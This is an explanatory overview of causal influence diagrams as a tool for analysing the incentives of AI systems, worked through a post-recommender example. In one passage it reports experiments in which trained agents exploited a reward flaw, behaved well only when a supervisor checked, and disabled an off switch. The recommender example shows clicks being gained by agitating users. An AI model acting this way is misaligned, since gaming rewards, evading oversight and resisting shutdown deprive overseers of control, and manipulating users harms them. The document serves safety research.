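# Causal influence diagrams and the analysis of AI systems' incentives

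## What influence diagrams are and what they say about incentives

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for the quantities its designers train or build it to maximise. An agent here is anything that picks actions to raise some score, even a program that forecasts exam grades. Researchers use these graphs to study incentives, meaning what a system would benefit from knowing or changing, given how developers train or reward it.

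An objective that looks harmless can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. In the first, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades, and wants the predictions to be accurate without treating students differently by gender or race. In the second, a system chooses posts for a user and is scored on clicks. Its designers want it to match the user's interests without resorting to polarising posts that make the user click more predictably. In both cases the objective covers only the first goal. Whether the system also meets the second depends on the causal relationships in its environment.

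### From decision analysis to AI systems

Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make hard choices. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of a piece of information numerically, as the improvement in expected outcome from learning it before choosing. To compute such values, analysts drew decision trees, which branch at every choice and chance event and so grow exponentially with the number of variables.

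According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree, so the diagrams were meant to yield smaller trees that needed fewer probability estimates. They also turned out to help people communicate. Howard and Matheson begin with this benefit in *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s. They say mathematical formalism is a poor way to communicate with most people, who have no training in it.

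Howard and Matheson still converted the diagram into a decision tree before solving it. In 1986, Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* gave an algorithm that finds the best rule for each decision directly from the diagram. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of Bayesian networks (graphs of chance variables, with no decisions in them), criticized the early diagrams in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*. He argued that they had only a mild influence on automated reasoning because they lacked a formal basis for properties such as independence between variables. D-separation, the independence test that CIDs rely on, comes from work on Bayesian networks.

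In all of this work, people draw the diagram to help themselves choose well. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) instead applies it to a machine-learning system. The system is the decision-maker, its designer or auditor draws the diagram, and the best policy is used to predict where training will push the system rather than to give advice. The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose researchers use causal models to study agents, lists the 2019 paper as superseded by the 2021 one, so the definitions below follow the later version where the two differ.

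### A recommender drawn as a diagram

The diagram for the post recommender, based on the example in the 2021 paper, has five nodes, with six arrows connecting them. Three are chance nodes, variables that the agent does not set directly: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the influenced opinions that the user holds after reading. The choice of posts is a decision node, drawn as a square in most diagrams. Clicks are a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond or an octagon, whose value the system has to maximise.

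| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| original opinions → model of opinions | the estimate comes from past behaviour, which the user's opinions shaped |
| model of opinions → posts | the estimate is available when the system chooses |
| original opinions → influenced opinions | people mostly go on thinking what they thought before |
| posts → influenced opinions | reading can change minds |
| posts → clicks | some posts attract more clicks than others |
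| influenced opinions → clicks | users click on what they have come to care about |

The second arrow, from the model to the posts, is the diagram's only information link. An information link is an arrow into a decision node, and it shows what the agent observes when it decides. No link runs from the original opinions to the posts, so the system has access to those opinions only through its estimate.

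A CID must also be acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. A quantity that changes over time therefore needs a separate node for each moment that matters, which is why opinions appear twice.

A directed path is a route that follows the arrows, and the nodes reachable from X this way are X's descendants. Two directed paths lead from posts to clicks. One is the direct arrow, and the other is posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The worry about manipulation concerns the second path.

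Adding functions and probabilities to the diagram turns it into a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which specifies how every node except the decision gets its value. The decision node, here the posts node, has no rule until the agent adopts a policy. A policy maps what the agent observes to a decision, possibly with some randomness. For example, the recommender's policy could be to show political posts to users whose estimated interest in politics is high, and apolitical posts to everyone else. The policy can't depend on whether users really are angry about politics, because no information link carries that fact to the decision.

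Choosing a policy π gives every variable in the model a probability distribution, so the utility has an average. This average is the expected utility of π, E_π[𝒰], where 𝒰 is the sum of all utility nodes (here just clicks). A policy is optimal if it maximizes E_π[𝒰], and there may be several optimal policies.

The 2021 results cover only graphs with a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this is enough to represent supervised learning and bandit problems, in which a system makes one-shot choices and learns from the outcome. A single decision can also represent a long sequence of actions in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, if the decision is the choice of the whole policy at the outset.

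### Observing a variable and intervening on it

In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) define A as a cause of B if an external intervention that changes A would also change B. Their example has three variables: rain, a sprinkler and the state of the grass. If the sprinkler runs mostly on dry days, seeing it run is evidence that it is not raining. Switching it on by hand still wets the grass but gives no evidence about the weather. Carey and colleagues turn this example into an influence diagram by letting an agent control the sprinkler. The agent now chooses the probability that the sprinkler runs given rain or no rain, which was fixed in the original model.

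An intervention, usually written do(X = x), replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the graph, this means cutting the arrows into X. The intervention can then affect only X and its descendants.

The two operations give different results in the recommender. Many users who saw political posts were already political, because the system chose the posts based on its estimate. Their high click rate, P(clicks | posts = political), therefore reflects both the effect of the posts and the kind of user who receives them. P(clicks | do(posts = political)) is the click rate if someone overrode the system and showed political posts to everybody, so it measures only the effect of the posts.

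Arrows in classical influence diagrams do not in general have to be causal. An arrow between two chance nodes can mean only that one is relevant to the probability of the other, and a stricter tradition requires causal structure only downstream of the decision. That is enough for choosing good decisions but not for analyzing incentives. Everitt and colleagues show this with pairs of diagrams that have the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives.

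Suppose that in the recommender example opinions followed posts exactly, so that anyone who saw political posts became political. A second diagram could then omit the arrow from influenced opinions to clicks and attribute the whole effect to the arrow from posts. It would fit the data as well as the true diagram whatever policy the system followed, and the same posts would be optimal under both. But the change of opinion helps produce the clicks in the first diagram and is a by-product in the second. No amount of watching the system run can show which is right; that requires intervening on opinions or knowing how the parts work. All causal modelling has this difficulty, but it is less of a problem for designers of AI systems, because many of the arrows follow from their own choices about what the system observes and what it is scored on.

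### Reading information off the graph: d-separation

Some incentive tests also depend on whether learning one variable's value could reveal anything about another, given what the agent already observes. The d-separation rule determines this from the graph alone, without any numbers.

The rule applies to each path separately. A path is any route along the edges, with or against the arrows, and each node in the middle of it sits in one of three patterns. In a graph that the 2019 paper borrows from Pearl, a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm makes a security company call. This graph contains two of the patterns, and adding a radio bulletin that reports earthquakes introduces the third.

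- Chain, burglar → alarm → call: the call is evidence of a burglar, but to someone who already knows whether the alarm went off it adds nothing.
- Fork, bulletin ← earthquake → alarm: the bulletin makes an alarm more likely, but not for someone who already knows whether there was an earthquake.
- Collider, burglar → alarm ← earthquake: burglars and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other, but once the alarm has sounded, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

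Observing the middle node closes a chain or a fork, while a collider is closed until its middle node or any of that node's descendants is observed. A path is closed if any chain, fork or collider along it is closed. A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if it closes every path between them. If any path stays open, X and Y are d-connected given Z.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the rule in their 2019 paper with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. Physical activity affects fitness, but the system observes only a step count, a proxy for activity. If the system also receives an estimate of walking distance computed from the steps alone, that estimate is redundant, because every path from it to fitness is closed given the step count and the recommendation. The step count itself remains connected to fitness through physical activity.

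In the recommender example, even when the model of opinions and the chosen posts are known, the path original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks remains open because the influenced opinions are not observed. The original opinions could therefore still carry information about clicks that the model lacks.

Two theorems connect the graph to probabilities. If Z d-separates X from Y, then P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z) for any conditional probabilities assigned to the graph's variables. If Z leaves X and Y d-connected, then at least one choice of these probabilities makes them dependent given Z, though they can still be independent under other choices.

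### What counts as an incentive

In this literature, an incentive is a property of optimal policies in a model. Some definitions compare the best expected utility the agent can achieve with and without some advantage, such as one more observation. Others depend on whether all optimal policies share a feature. For instance, Carey and colleagues count unfairness as incentivised when every optimal predictor is unfair.

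The word "every" matters because some optimal policies respond to information they don't need. Suppose two posts get equally many clicks from each user. One optimal policy picks between them by coin toss, and another picks by the user's surname. The second policy responds to surnames, but the objective gives no incentive to do so, since a system that ignored surnames could get just as many clicks.

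The definition doesn't refer to wishes or feelings, so even a lookup table can have incentives in this sense. Some trained systems may not behave as their incentives suggest, because training may stop well short of the optimum or settle on a policy that does well for some reason the diagram omits. The argument from incentives to behaviour is that training on an objective selects for policies that score higher on it, so we should expect features common to all the best policies as training improves. How far this holds for real systems has to be tested by experiment.

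A graph alone is usually not enough to determine whether an incentive is present. The recommender's graph has an arrow from posts to opinions, but in a particular population the posts might not change opinions at all, and the recommender then could not gain clicks by influencing opinions. In the theory, a graph therefore "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it.

A graphical criterion is a rule for inspecting the paths in a graph to decide whether an incentive is possible. The criterion is sound if no model with that graph has an incentive it rules out. It is complete if every incentive it does not rule out is present in at least one model with that graph. A sound but incomplete criterion would fail to rule out some incentives that could be ruled out from the graph alone. Everitt and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that the criteria for all four incentive concepts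 are sound and complete.

Completeness needed a separate proof because it does not follow from the corresponding theorem about d-separation. For example, a variable might affect how much clicks vary from day to day without affecting which post gets the most clicks on average. Clicks then depend on the variable, so the two are d-connected, but a system that maximises average clicks gains nothing by observing it. The 2021 paper proves completeness by constructing, for any graph that passes the test, a model in which the incentive is present.

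"Not admitted" is a much stronger verdict than "admitted" because it holds for every set of numbers, so it is useful to a designer who knows a system's structure but has no measurements. "Admitted" means only that the structure does not rule out the incentive, which may still be absent from the system at hand. The graph also doesn't show how strong the incentive would be relative to others. Even "not admitted" applies only to models that share the graph. If the designers leave out an arrow that exists in the world, a sound criterion can give the verdict "not admitted" for a system that has the incentive they were looking for.

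## Drawing the diagram of an AI system

Analysts draw a diagram to answer a particular question about a system, and the question determines which nodes the diagram needs. An analyst might ask whether training on clicks rewards the post recommender for changing what users think. That diagram needs a node for the opinions users hold after reading. An analyst who wanted to know whether the recommender treats older users differently would need a node for age and could probably leave out the later opinions.

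### Choosing nodes and arrows

The next step is to settle whether the decision is one selection of posts, the whole policy, or the training run that produces the policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat on a wall fails this test, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Most policies learned by reinforcement learning resemble the thermostat, because they stop changing when training ends. A diagram whose decision is the policy therefore describes the training process. If users began to react differently to posts, the diagram would predict what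 the next training run produces, but the deployed recommender would keep its existing policy.

The utility node should be the number that the training code computes, even if the designers wanted something else. For the recommender, that number is logged clicks, including any accidental ones, and user satisfaction is at most a chance node. Drawing satisfaction as the utility would hide the mismatch between clicks and satisfaction that the analysis should find. Utility nodes also can't have outgoing arrows. If the click count affects something else, such as the next estimate of the user's opinions, it has to be a chance node, with a separate utility node that copies it.

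The next step is to add the variables in between. Kenton and colleagues recommend including things that the agent could use as a means of influence or that matter in themselves. It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to set it, so "engagement" is a poor node until someone defines it. The values of a variable have to cover every possible outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. For example, "posts shown" and "number of political posts shown" don't belong in the same diagram, because nobody can change the number while leaving the posts as they are.

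Information links should match the inputs that the system actually receives, because adding an extra link as a precaution can hide an incentive. The recommender, for example, chooses posts based only on an estimate of users' original opinions. If an analyst drew a link from the opinions themselves to the posts, d-separation would class the estimate as useless, since it would add no information about clicks once the opinions were known.

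An extra arrow into a chance or utility node does less damage, provided it doesn't create a loop. The function for that node can simply ignore one of its inputs, so the graph still covers the true system, though it may rule out fewer incentives. Leaving an arrow out is the stronger claim. It means that if everything else in the diagram stays fixed, changing one variable never changes the other. The recommender's five nodes form ten pairs, and four of these have no arrow:

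- Original opinions and posts: the system learns about opinions only through its estimate.
- Original opinions and clicks: users who now hold the same opinions and see the same posts click equally often, whatever they used to think.
- Model of opinions and influenced opinions, and model of opinions and clicks: the estimate affects users only through the choice of posts. A label such as "because you follow politics" could break both claims.

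The diagram must also include any cause that two of its variables share, because a SCIM requires the unmodelled causes of different variables to be independent. For example, an election campaign needs its own node if it both shifts people's opinions and makes them click more.

### Why every arrow has to be causal

The older convention, from Heckerman and Shachter's work in the 1990s, requires causal structure only downstream of the decision. This means that every variable the decision can affect must be a descendant of the decision. Everitt and colleagues give a numerical example of what this convention misses.

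Suppose a decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and the utility is W + D. Since W always equals D, someone could redraw the diagram without the arrow from W to the utility and write the utility as 2D. In both versions the utility is 0 when D is 0 and 2 when D is 1, so they agree under every policy. Both also satisfy the older convention, because W and the utility are descendants of D in each.

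Forcing W to 0 while keeping D at 1 distinguishes the two versions. The utility drops to 1 in the original but stays at 2 in the redrawn version. In the original, half of the utility comes through W, so the agent has an incentive to control W. The redrawn graph would rule out that incentive because it has no path from D through W to the utility.

Reversing an arrow upstream of the decision causes a similar problem. In the recommender diagram, an arrow runs from the users' original opinions to the system's estimate. Reversing it could leave the probabilities the same under every policy, since a correlation between two variables can be written in either direction. But the reversed diagram has no directed path from original opinions to posts, so it would imply that changing users' opinions before they visit the site has no effect on what the site shows them.

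### Testing which nodes are decisions

In a system with several trained parts, it may not be obvious which parts make decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose an experiment to find out. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Ice makes it slide the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the cheese were on the right with probability only 0.1, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left.

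An ordinary diagram of the mouse example has three nodes: choice → position → utility. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each node, representing the rule that determines it. The mechanism for position contains the probability of slipping, the mechanism for utility contains the location of the cheese, and the mechanism for choice is the mouse's decision rule. In the resulting mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the utility mechanism to the decision rule, because moving the cheese changes what the mouse learns to do.

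To intervene on a mechanism, an experimenter changes it in every episode, waits for learning to settle, and looks at the new decision rule. Changing a variable in a single later episode would give the mouse no chance to adapt.

The mouse adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese, so adaptation alone doesn't reveal what it is after. The procedure therefore includes two further checks:

- Is the variable a goal or only a means? Cut its effects on everything after it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was, so position is a means. The response to the cheese survives this check.
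- Does the node adapt because of its consequences? Cut the node's own effects. If the choice no longer moved the mouse, the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was.

A node that adapts in this way is a decision, and the goal it adapts to is a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, linked by the effects of its decisions on its own utilities, and separate from every other agent's group.
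2. Agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism, which requires them to find out about it.
3. An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks by the same fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions adapt because of their consequences.
5. The experimenter can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. It fails in an assistance game, in which a robot learns a human's preferences by watching and both have the same utility. The procedure then treats the human and the robot as a single agent. The assumption also fails if an agent's choice affects only someone else's utility, and the procedure then classes that choice as a chance node. The second assumption is also a problem for trained systems, because a slow learner that hasn't yet noticed a change looks just like the thermostat. Kenton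 and colleagues work through their examples by reasoning and don't run the test on a trained system. The full experiment would be most practical in simulation, where changing mechanisms is easy.

Whether a variable is labelled a decision or a utility also depends on which other variables the analyst includes. For example, a blueprint may determine how a factory builds a thermometer, which in turn determines whether the readings are correct. In a diagram with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the analyst leaves out correctness instead. All three diagrams are reasonable descriptions of the same system.

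### The environment and the algorithm's assumptions

Even an accurate diagram of the environment can lead to wrong predictions about what a system learns, because the learning algorithm may rely on assumptions that are false in that environment. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied this for systems whose actions a supervisor can override. They extend the Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability that each action is executed, based on the state and the policy. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the system before letting it act.

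Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of taking action a in state s by solving

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor below 1, and the maximum is over next actions a′. This equation assumes that the system will be free to take the best next action. The override probabilities don't appear in it, so its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, even if a supervisor intervened throughout training.

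Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the policy's next action instead of the maximum. With overrides, the "next action" can mean the one that the policy selects or the one that the system carries out. Langlois and Everitt call these two versions virtual and empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account but chooses its current action as if that action would not be overridden, and its equations sometimes have no solution. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, account for every override.

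Langlois and Everitt tested all four methods in a small simulated environment. The system chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, though 10% of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the system enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column of the table comes from a separate gridworld where the system could disable its off switch.

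| Method | Preferred setting | Action in simulation | Attempted action in reality | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | leaves it alone |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | leaves it alone |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | disables it |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | disables it |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept getting caught, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Ignoring overrides has a drawback, however. In another gridworld, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made later moves partly random, and agents trained with the two methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. The 2021 experiments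 used tiny environments, and the convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, so neither shows how large neural networks would respond to a supervisor.

Langlois and Everitt draw the causal structure that the algorithm optimises, which can differ from the environment that generates its data. Calling this structure the agent's "beliefs" would be misleading, because Q-learning's update rule assumes that there are no overrides, and experience with overrides doesn't correct that assumption. For Q-learning, the analyst therefore needs a diagram without overrides to predict the policy, and one with overrides to predict what happens when the system follows it. For evolution strategies, one diagram is enough for both predictions.

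### Systems that run over time

A recommender serves the same user many times, and what it does in one session can affect the next. The direct way to represent this is to unroll the process by drawing a copy of every variable for every session and connecting the copies. The diagram soon becomes large and contains many decisions. One way to reduce it to a single decision is to fix the policies for the later sessions in advance and treat them as part of the environment.

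In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) build such models more compactly. They draw a single period and assign no function or probability distribution to its starting variables. A mapping then specifies which variables at the end of the period supply the starting values for the next. In the recommender, the influenced opinions at the end of one session would become the original opinions at the start of the next. Adding a discount factor turns the repeated period into a structural causal decision process.

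Benthall and Lujan also join two such models at shared variables, which they call a bridge. One of their examples is a consumer who decides how much to spend now and how much to save. If past spending matters later only through the savings that remain, savings alone can serve as the bridge. But if the consumer gets used to spending and enjoys the same amount less the next time, the bridge has to include past spending too. Similarly, if the recommender's users get bored with posts they have already seen, the bridge between sessions has to include those posts as well as the users' opinions.

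Joined models can be easier to solve if the later decisions and their observations d-separate the bridge from the later utilities. An analyst can then solve the later part once for each value of the bridge and use the results to solve the earlier part. With 1,000 possible policies in each part and ten bridge values, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

Benthall and Lujan also require the modeller to draw the agent's memory. In a standard analysis of decisions under partial information, the agent combines all its past observations into a belief about the hidden state. In a structural causal decision process, the agent remembers nothing unless the diagram has a variable that carries the information forward. Their framework also lets an agent choose how accurately to remember, with a larger penalty for greater accuracy. So far the framework covers only a single agent, its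 examples come from economics, and it includes no incentive tests of its own.

Kenton and colleagues do the opposite, collapsing a repeated process into one diagram. In their example, an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. Its policy in round two depends on the reward in round one, and therefore on the mechanism behind that reward. Summing out round one leaves a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives the mechanised graph of a single choice, so a one-shot diagram can represent learning over many rounds.

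Folding assumes that the mechanisms stay the same from round to round. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams can't easily express causal relationships that change over time, as they might if the site added a comment section halfway through.

### Common errors and their signs

Some mistakes become visible when the analyst compares the diagram with data or with what engineers know about the system.

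| Sign | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The arrows form a loop | One node stands for a quantity at two different times |
| Two variables remain correlated although the graph d-separates them | An arrow or a common cause is missing |
| Nobody can describe an experiment that changes one node alone | The node is too vague, or it overlaps with another |
| An input that engineers know to be important looks useless | There is an information link from something the system never receives |
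| The trained system earns high reward in ways the diagram gives it no reason to | The utility node represents the designers' wish instead of the computed reward |

Other errors are harder to spot because the diagram looks reasonable. One is to treat a part that adapts as if it were fixed. In actor-critic learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor picks the action with the best prediction. The critic's objective is accurate prediction, so if it is the only decision-maker in the diagram, the control test finds no incentive to influence the environment or the reward. That conclusion is wrong for the system as a whole. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this case as an objection to incentive analysis. Kenton and colleagues reply that the adaptation test identifies the actor as a second agent. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent also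 gives the expected result.

A policy can also be mistaken for an ordinary variable. Langlois and Everitt drew the policy as a decision node with an information link from the override rule, which could lead readers to conclude that the system sees the supervisor's intervention before it acts. Kenton and colleagues redrew the diagram so that the system observes only the current state before each action, and used an arrow between mechanisms to show how overrides affect the learned policy.

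The most serious case is the recommender. To remove its incentive to change opinions, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, no path leads from influenced opinions to the utility. But developers commonly train such models on past clicks, which reflect how earlier posts changed people's minds. If users reacted to posts differently, training would produce a different click predictor and therefore a different recommender policy. Everitt and colleagues warned that the predictions must leave out this effect, which developers could try to ensure by, for example, training the predictor on posts offered individually. But the diagram is the same whether or not developers follow that advice.

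Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the graphical tests only when no mechanism except a decision rule depends on another mechanism. Analysts of this recommender therefore need to find out how the developers trained the click predictor before relying on the diagram.

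## Adding functions and probabilities to the diagram

The diagram of the post recommender shows that posts can change opinions and that both can affect clicks. It can't show which post gets the most clicks, because that depends on how strong each effect is. To work out the optimal policy, an analyst has to add probabilities to the diagram. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) contains these probabilities and also the functions that some definitions of incentives rely on.

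### The four parts of the model

Everitt and colleagues define a SCIM as a graph, a set of unmodelled causes, a set of functions and a probability distribution, written ⟨𝒢, ℰ, F, P⟩.

- 𝒢 is a causal influence diagram in which every variable has finitely many possible values and the values of the utilities are real numbers.
- ℰ contains one unmodelled cause for each variable. It stands for everything outside the diagram that influences the variable, such as the user's mood that day.
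- F contains a function for every variable except the decisions. The function takes the variable's parents in the graph and its unmodelled cause, and returns exactly one value.
- P gives the probabilities of the unmodelled causes, which must be independent of one another.

All the randomness in the model comes from the unmodelled causes. The decision has an unmodelled cause too, which allows a policy to randomise. A policy π supplies the missing function for the decision, and adding it to F turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model (SCM). Given values for the unmodelled causes, one can then compute every variable by following the arrows.

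The statistician Philip Dawid proposed this kind of model in 2002 and called it a functional influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues preferred a name that matched the more common term SCM. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) credits their 2021 paper with the first fully formal presentation. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) describes a related "canonical form", which requires every variable downstream of a decision to be a deterministic function of its parents, so that the diagram can be used to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

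### The recommender with numbers

This version of the recommender uses invented numbers for illustration. To keep the arithmetic short, the system observes the user's original opinion directly, so the diagram no longer needs a node for its estimate. The four remaining nodes are the original opinion O, the post D, the influenced opinion I and the click U, which is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The arrows are O → D, O → I, D → I, D → U and I → U.

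Users arrive agitated with probability 0.3 and otherwise calm. Agitated users stay agitated whatever they read. Calm users stay calm after a calm post, but an inflammatory post agitates them with probability 0.6. The probability of a click depends on the post and on the user's opinion after reading:

| | User calm after reading | User agitated after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.5 | 0.6 |
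| Inflammatory post | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A SCIM needs functions that produce these probabilities. For I, the unmodelled cause can be whether the user is susceptible, which is true with probability 0.6. The function returns "agitated" if O is agitated, or if the post is inflammatory and the user is susceptible. For U, the unmodelled cause can be a whole number from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. The user clicks if the number is no higher than ten times the probability in the table, so a calm user shown a calm post clicks if the number is 5 or lower.

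Since the system observes O, it can choose separately for each kind of user. Agitated users click on a calm post with probability 0.6 and on an inflammatory one with probability 0.8, so the inflammatory post is better for them. Calm users click on a calm post with probability 0.5. An inflammatory post agitates 60% of them and leaves the rest calm, so its click probability is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

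The inflammatory post therefore gets more clicks on average from calm users too, although those who stay calm dislike it. The optimal policy is to show everyone inflammatory posts, which gets 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.632 clicks per user, compared with 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53 for showing everyone calm posts.

In a variant of the model, inflammatory posts agitate calm users with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. The click probability for a calm user who sees one falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. This is less than the 0.5 from a calm post, so the best policy now depends on the user.

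| Policy | Clicks per user, original model | Clicks per user, variant |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts for everyone | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Inflammatory posts for agitated users only | 0.59 | **0.59** |
| Inflammatory posts for calm users only | 0.572 | 0.488 |
| Inflammatory posts for everyone | **0.632** | 0.548 |

Randomising can't improve on the best row, because a random policy earns a weighted average of the rows. The optimal policy switches when the probability of agitating a calm user is 0.5, because both posts then earn 0.5 clicks from calm users. The two versions have the same graph, but the optimal policy raises the share of agitated users from 30% to 72% in the original model and leaves it at 30% in the variant.

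### Potential responses and nested counterfactuals

Finding these policies took only probabilities. The functions matter for questions about what would have happened to the same user under other circumstances.

A potential response, written W_x, is the value W would take under the intervention do(X = x), with the unmodelled causes unchanged. For example, U_calm is whether a particular user would click if someone set the post to calm. The unmodelled causes are held fixed so that U_calm describes the same user.

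A nested counterfactual uses one potential response to define another. U_{I_d} is the utility under the actual decision, but with I as it would have been under decision d. To compute it, we first set the decision to d and work out I. We then return to the actual decision, fix I at that value, and work out U. The alternative decision d can therefore affect utility only through I.

Suppose a user arrives calm and is susceptible, and the unmodelled cause of clicking has the value 4. The system shows the user an inflammatory post.

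| Quantity | Post | Opinion after reading | Threshold | Click? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, what happens | inflammatory | agitated | 8 | yes |
| U_calm | calm | calm | 5 | yes |
| U_{I_calm} | inflammatory | calm | 2 | no |

The system would have got this click with either post. But given that it showed the inflammatory one, it got the click only because the post changed the user's opinion. We can see this dependence by comparing U with U_{I_calm}, but not by comparing U with U_calm.

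Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) introduce the same construction in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* with the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online. This affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is the test result if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Researchers in causal mediation, which divides an effect among the paths that carry it, call the average change in the outcome from changing only attendance in this way a natural indirect effect.

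### What experiments can't settle

The probabilities in the recommender model don't determine the functions, and different functions can give different counterfactuals. For example, if a user who arrived calm clicked on an inflammatory post, whether the same user would have clicked on a calm post can depend on which functions the model uses.

Answering this requires updating the probabilities of the unmodelled causes to reflect what happened, changing the post, and recomputing the probability of a click. In the model above, a calm user clicks on an inflammatory post with probability 0.56. The probability that the same user would click whichever of the two posts was shown is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. The answer is therefore 0.38 / 0.56, or about 68%.

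A second version of the model replaces the single number from 1 to 10 with a separate number for each combination of post and opinion, all drawn independently. Every click rate stays the same under every intervention, but a click on the inflammatory post now gives no information about whether the user would have clicked on the calm one, so the answer drops to 50%. Nobody could distinguish the two versions by experimenting on posts, opinions and clicks, because nobody can show a user only the inflammatory post and also only the calm one.

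An analyst can still compute bounds. Balke and Pearl do this in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013, first published in 1994) by finding the highest and lowest answers among all functional models that fit the known probabilities. For this user, the range is 32% to 68% if susceptibility is independent of the unmodelled cause of clicking.

Pearl and Dawid also disagree about whether one of these functional models has to be the true one. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl holds that adding unobserved variables can turn any probabilistic causal model into a meaningful deterministic one. Dawid denies this, even though he proposed the functional influence diagram, and thinks Pearl's account of counterfactuals rests on unwarranted metaphysical assumptions. The paper develops an account for cases where no realistic deterministic version exists. It argues that if a probabilistic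 model is complete, the potential outcomes must be independent of each other, which would make the answer here 50%.

Nested counterfactuals raise a further difficulty because they combine potential responses of different variables. Carey distinguishes single-world queries, in which one set of interventions produces every variable, from cross-world queries, which involve contradictory interventions. U_{I_d} is cross-world whenever d differs from the actual decision, because the user has to form an opinion after reading one post and decide whether to click after reading another.

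Some users arrive calm and see a calm post. We may want to know how often they would click on the calm post if their opinions were as they would have been after an inflammatory one. Experiments can show that inflammatory posts agitate 60% of these users, and that the click rate on calm posts is 0.6 if something else agitates the users and 0.5 if they stay calm. If susceptibility to inflammatory posts is independent of the unmodelled cause of clicking, their click rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56.

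But the answer is 100% if the susceptible users are exactly those who would click on a calm post when agitated, and all the others would click on one when calm. With the opposite pattern, it can fall to 20%. Each of these populations can produce the same results in every experiment on the diagram's variables. Showing users the inflammatory post first and the calm one afterwards wouldn't tell the populations apart, since those users would have read both posts. A SCIM gives 56% because its definition requires unmodelled causes to be independent, an assumption that experiments can't check here.

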